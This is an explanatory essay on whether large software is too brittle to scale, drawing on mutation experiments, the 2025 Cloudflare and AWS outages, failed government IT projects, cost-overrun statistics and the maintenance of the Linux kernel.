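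Padding of that kind is only part of the explanation. *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022) reports a similar effect in formulas of 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications that a computer had assembled at random, without breeding. Deep changes to these formulas seldom mattered, even with 1,501 test cases. The effect also appears in code that people wrote for practical use. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* describes random edits to VIPS, an image-processing program in C. More than 53 percent of the edited versions compiled and produced identical output, and changes more than 30 nested functions deep almost never affected the output, even when they had corrupted an intermediate value.

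Real bugs seem to be masked less often than random damage. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) examined 386 bugs that developers had found and fixed, to see whether the error disappeared inside the faulty method (a small named piece of a program). It found no such cases among the real bugs, but did find some among artificial bugs planted in the same code. The real mistake was often in the line that returned the answer, so no later code in the method could hide the error. This is a good reason not to apply the masking rates from random damage directly to human mistakes. But the sample is biased against masked bugs, because developers would probably never have noticed a bug whose effects always disappeared.

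Langdon calls masking a two-edged sword because it keeps errors from reaching the output but also hides them from tests. A test catches a fault only if the faulty line produces a wrong value, the error persists, and the test checks something it affects. *Ripples of a Mutation* tracked these steps separately for more than 43,000 planted faults in 1.1 million test runs. Langdon's remedy is to put checks closer to the code they test.

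Closer checks would not catch every fault. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) accepts that distance makes tests less effective, but argues that some tests miss a fault because it also changes the answer they expect. For example, a payroll test that looked up the hourly rate in the same wrong table as the program would miss the error, because its expected answer would always match the program's.

A large program can therefore run well while containing many faults that have not yet caused problems. This weakens the simple brittleness argument, that any wrong character makes the program fail. It also gives some support to a subtler argument, that faults accumulate unnoticed until a new condition exposes them.

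### Two outages

The experiments above mostly used single programs, but large services consist of many programs that send one another data. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) describes planting faults in OpenStack, a set of cooperating programs that runs data centres. Small changes, such as one altered value, were more likely to leave the damaged program running, which gave it time to pass bad data to others. Larger changes more often stayed local or stopped the whole system. A crash can therefore be safer than a slightly wrong answer, because a crashed program stops sending data. Code written to handle errors absorbed many of the faults.

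Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for a large number of sites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that followed this pattern. Its own account traces the failure to a change in database permissions:

1. Engineers changed the permissions so that users could see some tables that had previously been hidden from their listings.
2. An existing query collected a list of traits that help to tell human visitors from automated ones. It did not specify which database it meant, so it now found many of the entries twice.
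3. The file built from this list grew to more than its usual size, and an automatic system sent it to machines across Cloudflare's network.
4. The program that handled traffic on those machines had a fixed limit on the number of traits. The limit was far above normal use, but the new file exceeded it.
5. The programmers had not provided for that case, so the program stopped with an error instead of carrying on with the previous file. Visitors to many websites got error pages.

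The change had reached only part of the database, and the system rebuilt the file every few minutes, so it sometimes sent out a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They ended the outage by stopping the bad files and sending out an older version of the file.

Every step before the last was harmless by itself. The query had worked until the permissions changed, and the limit had never mattered before. Having many machines did not help, because they all ran the same code and received the same file. The missile-defence satellites would have had the same problem, since they would all have shared one bug.

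The Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 began without anyone changing anything. Many of Amazon's cloud computing services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which other programs find through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. According to Amazon, one program drew up plans listing the current addresses, and several identical programs installed the plans independently, so that it wouldn't matter if one failed.

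One of these installers became unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, another installer had put a much newer plan in place. The slow installer overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other installer had started deleting outdated plans, and it deleted the old plan that had just gone live. DynamoDB's main address in that region no longer pointed to any servers, and the automatic system could not repair the entry, so engineers repaired it by hand.

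The failure then spread to the service that starts new rented computers, because that service tracked its machines through DynamoDB. When the database came back, the service had so many records to renew that its attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, making it longer. Engineers had to limit incoming work before the service could recover. Spare installers and retries are standard protections against failure, but here the spare installers helped cause the outage and the retries helped prolong it.

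Errors behaved differently in the outages and the experiments partly because information flowed in different directions. In Langdon's programs, thousands of intermediate results feed into one answer, and most of the information is lost on the way. In the outages, one file or address entry went out to a huge number of programs, and any error in it was copied along with the rest. So the masking of errors inside a program gives little protection to a network of programs that all rely on the same item. A large system's brittleness may depend more on how many things share a single source than on how many lines of code it has.

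Two outages can't show how common such failures are. They became famous because they spread, and nobody publishes an account of every permission change that had no effect. The experiments include harmless cases as well as harmful ones, but they don't measure how severe the rare failures are. A system can tolerate nearly all small faults and still occasionally fail badly enough to be unsuitable for some jobs.

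### Are living things any smoother?

Lanier wrote in 2000 that nature might seem less brittle than software. In a later essay he said living things have a "smoothness" that software lacks, meaning that a small change in genetic information makes a small change in the body. Eric Raymond, a programmer known for his writing on open-source software, called this claim a howler in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*. His counterexample was the fruit fly's homeobox genes, which help determine where each part of the body grows. A mutation in one of these genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be. According to Raymond, people overlook such failures because most of the victims die before birth.

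Raymond's example shows that biology is not always smooth, but not how smooth it usually is. Schulte and colleagues collected some figures for comparison. About 30 percent of the relevant mutations in hominids (humans and their close relatives) and about 16 percent in fruit flies have effectively no impact on survival and reproduction. In yeast, almost 40 percent of genes can be removed without apparent harm. The 36.8 percent for software is in the same range, which is surprising if software is uniquely brittle. But Schulte and colleagues warn that it is hard to conclude much from this comparison. Removing a whole gene is a different kind of damage from deleting one statement, and passing tests is a different standard from surviving in the wild.

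Raymond's remark about deaths before birth applies to software too. The sorting program survived 250 random edits because the researchers discarded every variant that failed, and natural selection removes failed organisms in much the same way. Someone who compares healthy animals with crashing computers is therefore comparing organisms that survived selection with programs that failed.

These figures count only changes that do no harm at all, but Lanier's claim was also about harmful changes. Many mutations make an organism only slightly taller or slightly weaker, and a pass-or-fail test can't detect that a program has become slightly worse. The evidence on this point is thinner, but Danglot and colleagues mention an experiment by Li and Yeung, who flipped single bits in six running multimedia and AI programs. Most of the results were still acceptable to a user, even if they weren't exactly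 right. How much error is acceptable depends on the program, since a few wrong pixels don't ruin a film but a wrong digit in an account number can send a bank transfer to a stranger.

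## Why do large software projects fail?

Cloudflare was able to end its outage by going back to an older file because it already had a working system. Many large projects run into trouble before they have one. Buyers may cancel them, accept them years late, or start using them and find that they don't do what the buyers need. People call all three outcomes failure, which is one reason published failure rates differ so much.

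### OS/360 and Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed IBM's work on OS/360, the usual example at Garmisch of the software crisis. In his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that the system was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first. The project failed mostly in its planning, since IBM did finish the system and customers used it for many years.

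Brooks traced much of the trouble to the man-month, the unit in which managers estimated labour. It implies that 100 people can do in one month what 10 people do in ten. That may be true of picking fruit, where the pickers hardly need to talk, but programmers have to agree on how their parts fit together. A team of n people contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs who may need to talk, the same formula that gives the number of module pairs that could conflict. A team of 10 has 45 pairs and a team of 100 has 4,950.

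Suppose everyone on a team spends 1 percent of their time coordinating with each colleague. In a team of 10, each person loses 9 percent of their time, so the team does the work of 9.1 people. A team of 50 does the work of 25.5 people. In a team of 100, each person loses 99 percent of their time, and the team does the work of one person. The 1 percent is invented, but if each colleague takes up any fixed share of a person's time, then beyond a certain size a larger team gets less done.

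Companies with thousands of programmers avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If 100 programmers work in ten groups of ten, and only the leaders talk to other groups, there are 495 pairs of people who talk instead of 4,950. This works only if the program can be divided in the same way as the people. On OS/360, a small team of designers wanted to write the specification but needed more time than the schedule allowed, so Brooks gave the job to a much larger group of programmers. The larger group finished late anyway, and he believed that their less coherent design added a great deal of debugging.

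Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks admitted that this was an oversimplification. In a simple example, five programmers are behind schedule, and their manager hires five more. For two months the newcomers are learning and produce nothing, while the original five spend half their time teaching them. After that, all ten work at full speed. If the original five had ten months of work left, the larger team finishes in six and a half. If they had three months left, hiring makes no difference. If they had two months left, the project takes two and a half. So the law holds near the end of a project, when too little time remains to make up the work lost to training. If the larger team also had to spend more time communicating, the manager would have to hire earlier to break even.

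Brooks also warned that repairs introduce new defects. If each repair creates r new bugs on average, then getting rid of 100 bugs takes

100 / (1 − r)

repairs. That is 125 repairs if r is 0.2, 200 if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the programmers never finish. This is change brittleness in numerical form, and it has a threshold: a project can go from expensive to hopeless after a fairly small rise in r. Brooks expected r to rise as a program aged, because repairs gradually spoil its structure.

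### Four government systems

In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration began planning the Advanced Automation System to replace its ageing air traffic control computers. *Why Software Fails* (2005), an IEEE Spectrum article by risk consultant Robert Charette, reports that the agency abandoned the project in 1994 after spending more than 2.6 billion dollars. By then, the predicted cost had tripled and the delivery date had slipped by several years.

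The FAA later replaced the computers at 20 control centres with a system called ERAM. According to the blog post *Software Failures and IT Management's Repeated Mistakes* (2025), ERAM was almost four years late and more than 500 million dollars over budget. The agency still formally accepted it in 2015, so at least that part of the job was possible.

The FBI's Virtual Case File is better documented, because government auditors examined it while it was failing. In 2001 the FBI began Trilogy, a programme to replace its computers, network and main investigative software. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's report, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), the FBI originally planned for the software to give agents access to the old case system through a web browser. After the attacks of 11 September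 2001, the FBI decided that it needed a completely new system, and needed it sooner.

Congress added 78 million dollars to speed up Trilogy, but the computers and network arrived in April 2004, only a month ahead of the original target. The contractor, SAIC, delivered the first version of the Virtual Case File on the accelerated date in December 2003, but the FBI rejected it because it was not functional and did not meet the requirements. In January 2005, an FBI official said SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The FBI cancelled the 170-million-dollar project that March, according to the Inspector General's 2006 audit of the planning for its successor, Sentinel.

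The auditors listed eight reasons for Trilogy's delays and rising costs, including vague and changing requirements, weak contracts and unrealistic schedules, but not defective code. The Inspector General's office found that the Virtual Case File still had no final requirements more than three years into the work. Charette wrote that the inspector general and outside experts had repeatedly told the FBI director that the system was impossible as defined.

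Sentinel had an estimated cost of 425 million dollars, including 120 million for the FBI's own staff and administration, according to the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit III* (2007). Agents began using it throughout the bureau in 2012. Sentinel did much of what the cancelled project was meant to do, as a later project also did in air traffic control.

In 2002 the UK government launched the National Programme for IT to give the National Health Service in England shared electronic records. In 2005 Charette reported that the programme would probably cost more than $14.3 billion to develop and another $50.8 billion to deploy. Officials had signed contracts for whole regions, so hospitals that worked in different ways had to adapt to the same system. In 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle the programme.

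Canada's Phoenix payroll system failed after launch. It had to apply about 80,000 pay rules and exchange data with 34 personnel systems across 101 agencies. According to the blog post, the government tried to do this for less than 60 percent of the vendor's proposed budget. Executives removed or postponed more than 100 of the 984 payroll functions, cut back testing and skipped the pilot. They launched Phoenix in 2016 knowing that it could not, for example, process retroactive pay.

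Within months, 70 percent of the 430,000 federal employees had been paid incorrectly, and the total cost has since passed 5.1 billion Canadian dollars. Better code in the remaining functions could not have corrected pay that depended on a missing function.

### What counts as a failure?

Charette estimated in 2005 that organisations abandon 5 to 15 percent of their software projects before or shortly after delivery. From his own experience, he put the figure at 15 to 20 percent for projects budgeted at $10 million or more. He also cited studies in which large projects failed three to five times as often as small ones.

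The brittleness argument predicts a failure rate that rises with size, but failures at these rates add little to the cost. If one large project in five fails and each attempt has the same chance, a buyer who keeps trying needs 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 attempts on average. At a failure rate of 90 percent, the buyer would need ten. The argument is about programs far larger than any in the record, and nobody knows whether their failure rate would be closer to 20 percent or 100 percent.

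People quote much higher failure rates for ordinary software projects. Bjarnason's *Software Crisis 2.0* traces the popular claims of a 60 or 90 percent failure rate to the Chaos Report, a long-running series by a research firm called the Standish Group. Standish counted a project as successful only if it was on time, on budget and had all the features in the original plan. It called a finished project that missed any of these targets "challenged". Counting both challenged and cancelled projects as failures gives a very high rate, even though people may be using many of the challenged programs every day.

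Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef objected in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) that these definitions measure how well people estimate, and that they penalize underestimates of cost but not overestimates. Suppose two companies each spend 1.2 million dollars on identical programs. The one that estimated 1 million has a challenged project, and the one that estimated 2 million has a success, although its estimate was much worse. A company could therefore improve its success rate just by inflating its estimates.

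The same problem affects comparisons over time. In *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025), Charette wrote that worldwide spending on information technology had risen from 1.7 to 5.6 trillion dollars since 2005, adjusted for inflation, while success rates had not markedly improved. The flat success rate gives little sign that managers have learned from earlier failures, but it is compatible with the productivity gains that Kurzweil described. If programmers became twice as productive and their managers promised twice as much, just as many projects would be late.

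### The projects that cost ten times too much

The best data on cost overruns come from *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), which covers 5,392 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The researchers could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of these. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost about as much as estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The mean was 1.8, because a minority of projects went enormously over budget. The highest ratio came from a small job to customise a workflow program, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

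Above twice the estimate, the ratios roughly follow a power law, in which the probability density at a ratio x is proportional to x^−2.3. If a project has already cost twice its estimate, the chance that it will end up costing more than x times the estimate is

(x/2)^−1.3

This gives a 41 percent chance of exceeding four times the estimate, 16 percent for eight times and 5 percent for twenty times. If human heights followed this rule, one in twenty of the people taller than 2 metres would be taller than 20 metres. A manager who assumes that overruns follow a bell curve, as heights roughly do, will badly underestimate the risk of a very large overrun.

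A power law can also make an average meaningless. Projects that cost more than double their estimates can be divided into those that cost 2 to 4 times the estimate, those that cost 4 to 8 times, and so on. With an exponent of 2.3, each group has about 41 percent as many projects as the one before, but their ratios of cost to estimate are twice as large, so the sum of the ratios is about 81 percent of the previous group's. Sums that shrink at this rate have a finite total, so these projects have an average cost, about 8.7 times the estimate. If the exponent is below 2, each group's sum is larger than the previous one, so the total has no limit and there is no finite average.

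Flyvbjerg and colleagues found exponents below 2 when they fitted only the extreme projects, with cutoffs somewhere between 7 and 19 times the estimate. They concluded that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. No real project can cost an infinite amount, so in practice this means that the average of past projects is a poor guide, because one new disaster can change it a lot. The conclusion also depends on a small part of the data, since their fitted curve implies that only about a hundred projects cost more than seven times the estimate.

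When Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided the projects into three groups by budget, the tails did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against the claim that cost problems get worse with size, and it seems to contradict Charette's figures for large projects. But they left out cancelled projects, and buyers may cancel large ones more often. Half of the projects had budgets below about 700,000 dollars, so even the top third must include many that were far smaller than the Virtual Case File. And if managers allow for size in their estimates, costs could rise steeply with size without changing the ratio of actual to estimated cost.

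The researchers suspected that dependencies between components cause the extreme overruns, and they tested this by simulating projects with 300 components each. About half the components had no dependencies, but one was linked to 75 others and another to 25. In each run, one component chosen at random went over budget, and the same overrun spread to everything linked to it. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the exponent for real projects.

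This is a small example of the brittleness argument, because one local problem becomes expensive when it spreads. But the simulation only shows that the explanation is possible. The researchers assumed that an overrun passes to other components at full strength, and they took the largest overrun from their real data. The simulated tail also began at about 29 times the estimate, whereas the real one began at 2 times. The 1,500-dollar project is also hard to explain this way, since it can hardly have had hundreds of components of its own, though it may have been connected to a large system.

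### Brittle code or bad management?

Charette thought that bad decisions by managers were probably the greatest single cause of software project failure, and that people could generally isolate and fix technical errors. He also thought that software was fragile. He wrote that one or two bad lines in a 100,000-line program can cause major problems. His example was a system already in use, AT&T's telephone network, where a single mistyped character left 12 million subscribers without service in 1991.

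His examples mostly fit that view. The table also includes the US Air Force's attempt to replace its logistics software, described in the *Can We Still Govern?* newsletter article *From Customer to Hostage*.

| Cancelled project | Year | Spent | Main causes given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel reservations (hotel, car hire and airline companies) | 1992 | $165 million | Optimistic schedule, underestimated technical difficulty |
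| London Stock Exchange share settlement | 1993 | $600 million | Overcomplicated design, managers who avoided bad news |
| Washington State driver's licences | 1997 | $40 million | Pursuit of new technology instead of the requirements |
| Sydney Water billing | 2002 | A$61 million | Poor planning and specifications, many change requests |
| FBI Virtual Case File | 2005 | $170 million | Changing requirements, weak contracts and oversight |
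| US Air Force logistics | 2012 | $1 billion | Buyers with too little expertise |

Bugs are not the main cause in any row, although technical difficulty or design appears in the first two. But most of these explanations came from auditors, managers and consultants, who are better placed to notice a bad contract than a bad interface between modules. Most of the cost of brittle code may also lie outside cancelled projects. *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects* (Nielsen, 2025) quotes Charette's figures for the United States in 2022: $260 billion for failed development and $1.81 trillion for failures of software in operation. If those figures are roughly right, failed projects account for only about an eighth of the total.

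Management and brittleness are also hard to separate, because the cost of changing requirements depends on how hard the software is to change. If the FBI's contractor could have rearranged a half-built program in a week, the new plans after September 2001 would have cost little. Charette cited studies in which software specialists spent 40 to 50 percent of their time on avoidable rework, and he wrote that fixing an error after release can cost 100 times as much as fixing it during development. Bernardi (2025) cites Herb Krasner's similar estimate that almost half the money spent on a large system over 25 years goes to finding and fixing bugs. In Charette's account, a project usually fails when rework outgrows the budget for new work. Managers cause much of that rework, which is more expensive when the software is brittle. Late changes are expensive in construction too, such as moving a wall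 after the concrete has set.

Comparing organisations that had the same job helps separate the two causes. Air traffic controllers have traditionally tracked flights on strips of paper. Nav Canada, the private non-profit company that runs Canada's system, first tested electronic strips in 1998 and had them throughout the country by 2009. The FAA began trying in 1983, as part of the system it cancelled, and according to the blog post it now plans to finish in 2028. Both organisations could hire programmers and buy the same tools, so the difference between 11 years and 45 is probably due more to how they were run than to the nature of software. The comparison is imperfect because the American system is much larger.

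Good organisations also fail. The group that abandoned the travel reservation system in 1992 had earlier built Sabre, a hugely successful one. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which examined the Air Force failure, blamed the buyers' lack of expertise but added that possibly "nobody in the world" had known how long the system would take or what it would cost. Parnas had faced the same problem on his Navy project. A separate dispute is whether such surprises come from poor tools or from difficulty inherent in the problem, which Brooks later called essential complexity.

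On this evidence, poor requirements and management started most of these failures, brittleness made them more expensive, and novelty made the estimates unreliable. Charette, whose diagnosis is similar, told readers in 2025 not to expect AI coding tools to rescue large projects quickly, because such tools could do little about organisational politics and competing business demands. If he is right about the causes, the record of cancelled projects is weak evidence that code is too brittle for a general AI.

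### Is an AI laboratory like the FBI?

The FBI ordered a particular set of functions from an outside company, and its agents would have to use whatever the company delivered. Researchers who train neural networks instead try a change to the training code or data, measure the result and keep the change if it helps. Most of their experiments can fail without affecting users. They don't need a complete specification of an intelligent answer before they start, but they do need some way of telling better answers from worse ones.

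Bitlog's *Why are we so bad at software engineering?* (2020) argues that programmers are decent at their job when failure does little harm and they can try again, and bad at it otherwise. Its example is an app that the Iowa Democratic Party used to report the results of its presidential caucuses in February 2020. The app had to work on one particular night. People struggled to install it, it tended to freeze, and when officials tried to phone in the results instead, pranksters had jammed the lines.

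Some evidence suggests that working in small steps helps ordinary projects too. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 42 software projects. Those using flexible methods exceeded their labour estimates by 9 percent on average, compared with 29 percent for those that followed a fixed sequence of stages. The sample is small, and managers may choose flexible methods for easier projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not check the pattern in their own data because they had no record of which method each project used.

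The comparison with failed projects fits some of a laboratory's work better. A very large training run is expensive to repeat, and a product launch has a date and customers. Several of the causes on Charette's list, such as commercial pressure, immature technology and unrealistic goals, could easily apply to a company racing to build a general AI. Anyone who promises one by a certain year is also estimating how long it will take to build something nobody has built before, as IBM did with OS/360.

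Failure rates for single projects also answer a different question from whether anyone will succeed. If each attempt at a general AI had a 90 percent chance of failing, and 20 laboratories tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

As with the Eastport panel's missiles, this holds only if the failures are independent. Failures caused by bad management are largely independent, but if all the laboratories relied on the same method and it had a flaw nobody could fix, they would all fail together.

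## How do very large codebases keep working?

Auditors write about projects that fail, but the brittleness argument also has to account for very large programs that people use every day. One is Linux, the kernel inside Android phones and most of the world's servers. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly, so a fault in it can stop every other program on the machine. Thousands of people change Linux every few months. If each change had a fair chance of breaking a distant part of the code, and that chance rose steeply with size, the kernel should have become unusable when it was many millions of lines shorter.

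### How large is large?

The Linux kernel had 41,605,120 lines of source code just before version 7.4 entered testing on 1 November 2026, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*. About 31.4 million of those were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines. sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* gives a higher figure, 43.2 million, for an earlier version because it counts every file. The kernel took just under ten years to double from 20 million lines, by Leemhuis's count in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, and each new version adds about 400,000.

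The Linux kernel's developers also keep changing existing code. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 people in a 70-day cycle, or about 205 changes a day. Version 7.3, released in October 2026, had 18,765 changes from 3,021 people. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* adds that 807 of those people had never contributed before.

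Ten years ago, Google's codebase was already far larger. Nearly all the company's programmers share one repository, a store that holds the code and the history of every change. Potvin and Levenberg (2016), in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, put it at about two billion lines in nine million source files. Laforge (2016), in *Billions of lines of code in a single repository, SRSLY?*, wrote that 25,000 developers worked on it and changed as many lines each week as the whole Linux kernel contained. Even then, automatic systems made more changes than people did, about 24,000 a day compared with 16,000, according to a student presentation on Potvin and Levenberg's paper by MacMaster, Claycomb and colleagues.

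These sizes exaggerate how many parts have to work together. Google's repository holds many separate programs. More than half of Linux is drivers, each for a particular kind of device, and any one computer needs only a few of them. According to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, about a third of the new material in 7.4 was AMD's lists of definitions for its graphics chips. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still decides what goes into it, told people to ignore them. So neither codebase proves that people could maintain a single program of that size in which everything depended on everything else. Both have survived partly because their designers avoided building such a program.

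### Hiding decisions inside modules

Parnas published the main rule for this in 1972, thirteen years before he resigned from the missile-defence panel. His paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compared two designs for a small program that makes an alphabetical index from lines of text. In the obvious design, each module carries out one step, such as reading, sorting or printing, and works directly on the stored text, so a programmer who changes how the text is stored has to change nearly every module. In Parnas's design, one module handles the storage and the others get each character by calling it, so the same change affects only that module. Under this rule, which he called information hiding, designers list the decisions likely to change and put each one inside its own module.

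Modularity can greatly reduce the number of connections in a large program. If each module uses the interfaces of five others, a program with 1,000 modules has 5,000 connections, compared with 499,500 possible pairs. A program with 100,000 modules has 500,000 connections, compared with about 5 billion possible pairs. The number of connections grows in proportion to the number of modules, provided that the average module still needs only five others.

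For example, Android apps communicate through a Linux driver called Binder, which Google's programmers rewrote in a different programming language. In Linux 7.4, the maintainers deleted the old version, about 11,470 lines. According to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026), the interface to the apps did not change, so they work as before. The maintainers had kept both versions since Linux 6.18, which gave them time to find faults in the new one before deleting the old one.

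Information hiding works less well when programmers rely on behaviour that isn't specified in an interface, and Hyrum Wright observed that they eventually do. For example, the query that triggered the Cloudflare outage had worked only because some tables happened to be invisible to it.

### Tests, reviewers and the Space Shuttle

Information hiding limits how far a mistake spreads, but programmers still make mistakes. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) describes the usual defence. Programmers send their changes to a central site every day or week. The site combines them, rebuilds the whole system overnight and runs a large set of automated tests, including every test that has ever caught a bug. If any test fails, everyone keeps using the previous version until the programmer responsible has fixed the fault.

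These tests mainly prevent regressions. Old bugs tend to come back, because the obscure code that misled one programmer is likely to mislead the next. But Hoare mentioned reports that regression tests ran less than 30 percent of the code in a large system, so they could not find faults in the rest.

Code review, in which another programmer reads a change before it goes into the codebase, can catch some of what the tests miss. It also means at least two people have understood the new code, so it is less likely to become legacy code when one of them leaves. Corbet found that 56 percent of the changes in Linux 6.19 carried a reviewer's name and 10 percent a tester's. The true share of reviewed changes is probably higher, because the maintainers who accept changes also read them.

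But reviewers are scarce. One of them, Charles Keepax, reviewed 310 changes during that cycle, more than four a day. In Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*, Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, says his team was "completely overwhelmed", partly by minor changes that AI tools had prompted. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer of the memory-management code quit over the volume of poor AI-written changes.

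NASA's Space Shuttle flight software is the usual example of how few errors these methods can leave. Its programmers worked from extremely detailed specifications and reviewed each change in groups. When they found an error, they also looked for the weakness in their procedures that had let it through, and then for similar errors elsewhere in the program. Hoare recommended the same attitude, since a failed test is evidence about both the code and the methods that produced it.

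The Shuttle software's reliability was expensive. NASA paid a large permanent team to maintain a program that was tiny compared with Linux and did a narrow, stable job. Hoare cited a report that comprehensive testing made critical space software about four times as expensive as less rigorously tested code. The Shuttle shows that a complex program can have very few errors, but not that anyone could afford the same reliability for a program that is a hundred times larger and changes every day.

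### Releasing a little at a time

Releasing software in stages limits how many people are affected by faults that tests and reviewers miss. After each version of Linux, Torvalds accepts new features during a two-week merge window. He then publishes a test version, or release candidate, every Sunday for about seven weeks, so that volunteers run into faults before most users do. Distributors, who package Linux for ordinary users, adopt the finished version at their own pace. Cautious ones can wait for a version that the maintainers have promised to repair for years.

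Late in the release cycle, Torvalds wants fixes for regressions and little else. Kundu's *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* describes Torvalds's annoyance at developers who sent trivial fixes for old bugs just before the fifth release candidate of Linux 7.1. He said that even a trivial fix might break something, and that a "low chance is still not zero chance". Brooks had given the same warning about fixes. A fix made on the last day also misses the weeks of testing that an early one gets.

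This discipline has become harder to keep. The seventh release candidate of Linux 7.2, in August 2026, contained more than 400 fixes at a stage when fixes should have been tapering off. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reports that Torvalds attributed many of them to AI tools reviewing old code.

A company that runs its own service can install a new version on a few machines, watch for errors, and then either continue or return to the old version, which is called rollback. Rollback limits how long a fault lasts. Cloudflare's engineers ended their outage this way, though releasing the faulty file in stages might have confined it to the first few machines. Rollback restores only the program, so reinstalling last week's version of a payroll system does not recover money it has already overpaid.

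### Most bugs never bite

Hoare wrote his paper because a reasonable prediction had failed. Twenty years earlier, people had expected unreliable parts to severely limit the size of programs. Professionally written software reached customers with roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines, any of which could in principle have a spectacular effect. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code that received thousands of updates a year. Of several thousand deaths that one analysis attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software errors, even though hardly any of this software had a formal proof.

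Part of Hoare's answer was that software projects use the same management, testing and review as other branches of engineering. He thought theoretical research had also helped indirectly, through ideas such as information hiding. He gave some of the credit to deliberate over-engineering. Programmers check for conditions that should never arise, ignore implausible messages, and make the system restart quickly when all else fails. In one embedded system, extra programs searched the main tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values, which lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Resetting an entry might cut off a phone call, which a telephone company can accept, but Hoare noted that air traffic controllers could not accept the equivalent. Extra code can also cause failures, as the spare installers did in the Amazon outage.

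Fixing the bugs that people notice makes a program much more reliable, even though many others remain. Hoare suggested that this is because there are two kinds of bugs, a few that cause trouble almost at once and a great many that hardly ever do. People use even a general-purpose program in highly repetitive ways, and less than 20 percent of a large system's code ever runs in normal testing and use. The first users therefore soon run into most of the bugs on the common paths, and the rest are rarely triggered.

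He worked out how many there might be. Suppose that a mature system reveals 100 new errors a year, and that each is so unlikely to show itself that it would take 5,000 years to recur. Then the system must contain about

100 × 5,000 = 500,000

such errors. Programmers who fixed all 100 every year would need a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20 percent, even if their repairs caused no new bugs. Hoare concluded that beyond a certain point it is cheaper for everyone to leave rare errors alone. He presented the two kinds of bugs as a conjecture and suggested that researchers test it by tracing errors in real systems.

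Linux would have between 31,000 and 314,000 errors by Hoare's range of one to ten per thousand lines. These errors matter more now than his argument implies, because his expected wait of 5,000 years assumes that nobody is looking for them. An attacker can search for the rare input that triggers a bug and use it deliberately, and AI tools have made that search much faster. Linux is approaching 2,000 reported vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker might exploit) per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. At about five releases a year, that is 10,000 a year, a hundred times the rate in Hoare's example. Faster searching also helps defenders. At 10,000 repairs a year, they could remove a fifth of his half million errors in ten years instead of a thousand. But they have to repair the bugs before somebody exploits them, and every repair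 needs a reviewer.

### Do programs decay as they grow?

In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied how OS/360 changed from one release to the next and drew up what they called laws of program evolution. According to one, a program in use becomes less and less useful unless people keep changing it. According to another, a program gets more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. Lehman later proposed that the rate of work on a program stays roughly constant over its life.

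The law of increasing complexity is hard to refute because of the word "unless". If a program doesn't become more complex, that can always be explained by saying that somebody did the work needed to prevent it. It is more useful to ask how much work that takes. If it takes up more and more of the developers' time as the program grows, they should have less time for everything else.

Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* lists the number of commits (recorded changes) in every merge window since 2011. Averaged over each series of versions, they are:

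| Versions | Years | Commits per merge window |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 to 3.19 | 2011–2015 | 10,800 |
| 4.0 to 4.20 | 2015–2018 | 12,400 |
| 5.0 to 5.19 | 2019–2022 | 13,100 |
| 6.0 to 6.19 | 2022–2026 | 13,100 |
| 7.0 to 7.4 | 2026 | 15,400 |

Developers changed the Linux kernel at almost exactly the same rate from 2019 to early 2026, while it grew by many millions of lines. This fits Lehman's constant rate surprisingly well. The jump in the rate in 2026 does not fit, and Torvalds attributes it mainly to AI tools.

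The number of commits could stay steady even if each change takes more work, because more people may be contributing. The number of developers set a record in kernel 6.18 and again in 6.19, but both releases had merge windows of about average size, so each developer contributed fewer changes on average. This could mean that changes are getting harder, or that the kernel is attracting more occasional contributors. Corbet found that 36 percent of the people who first contributed during the 5.x series never appeared in another release.

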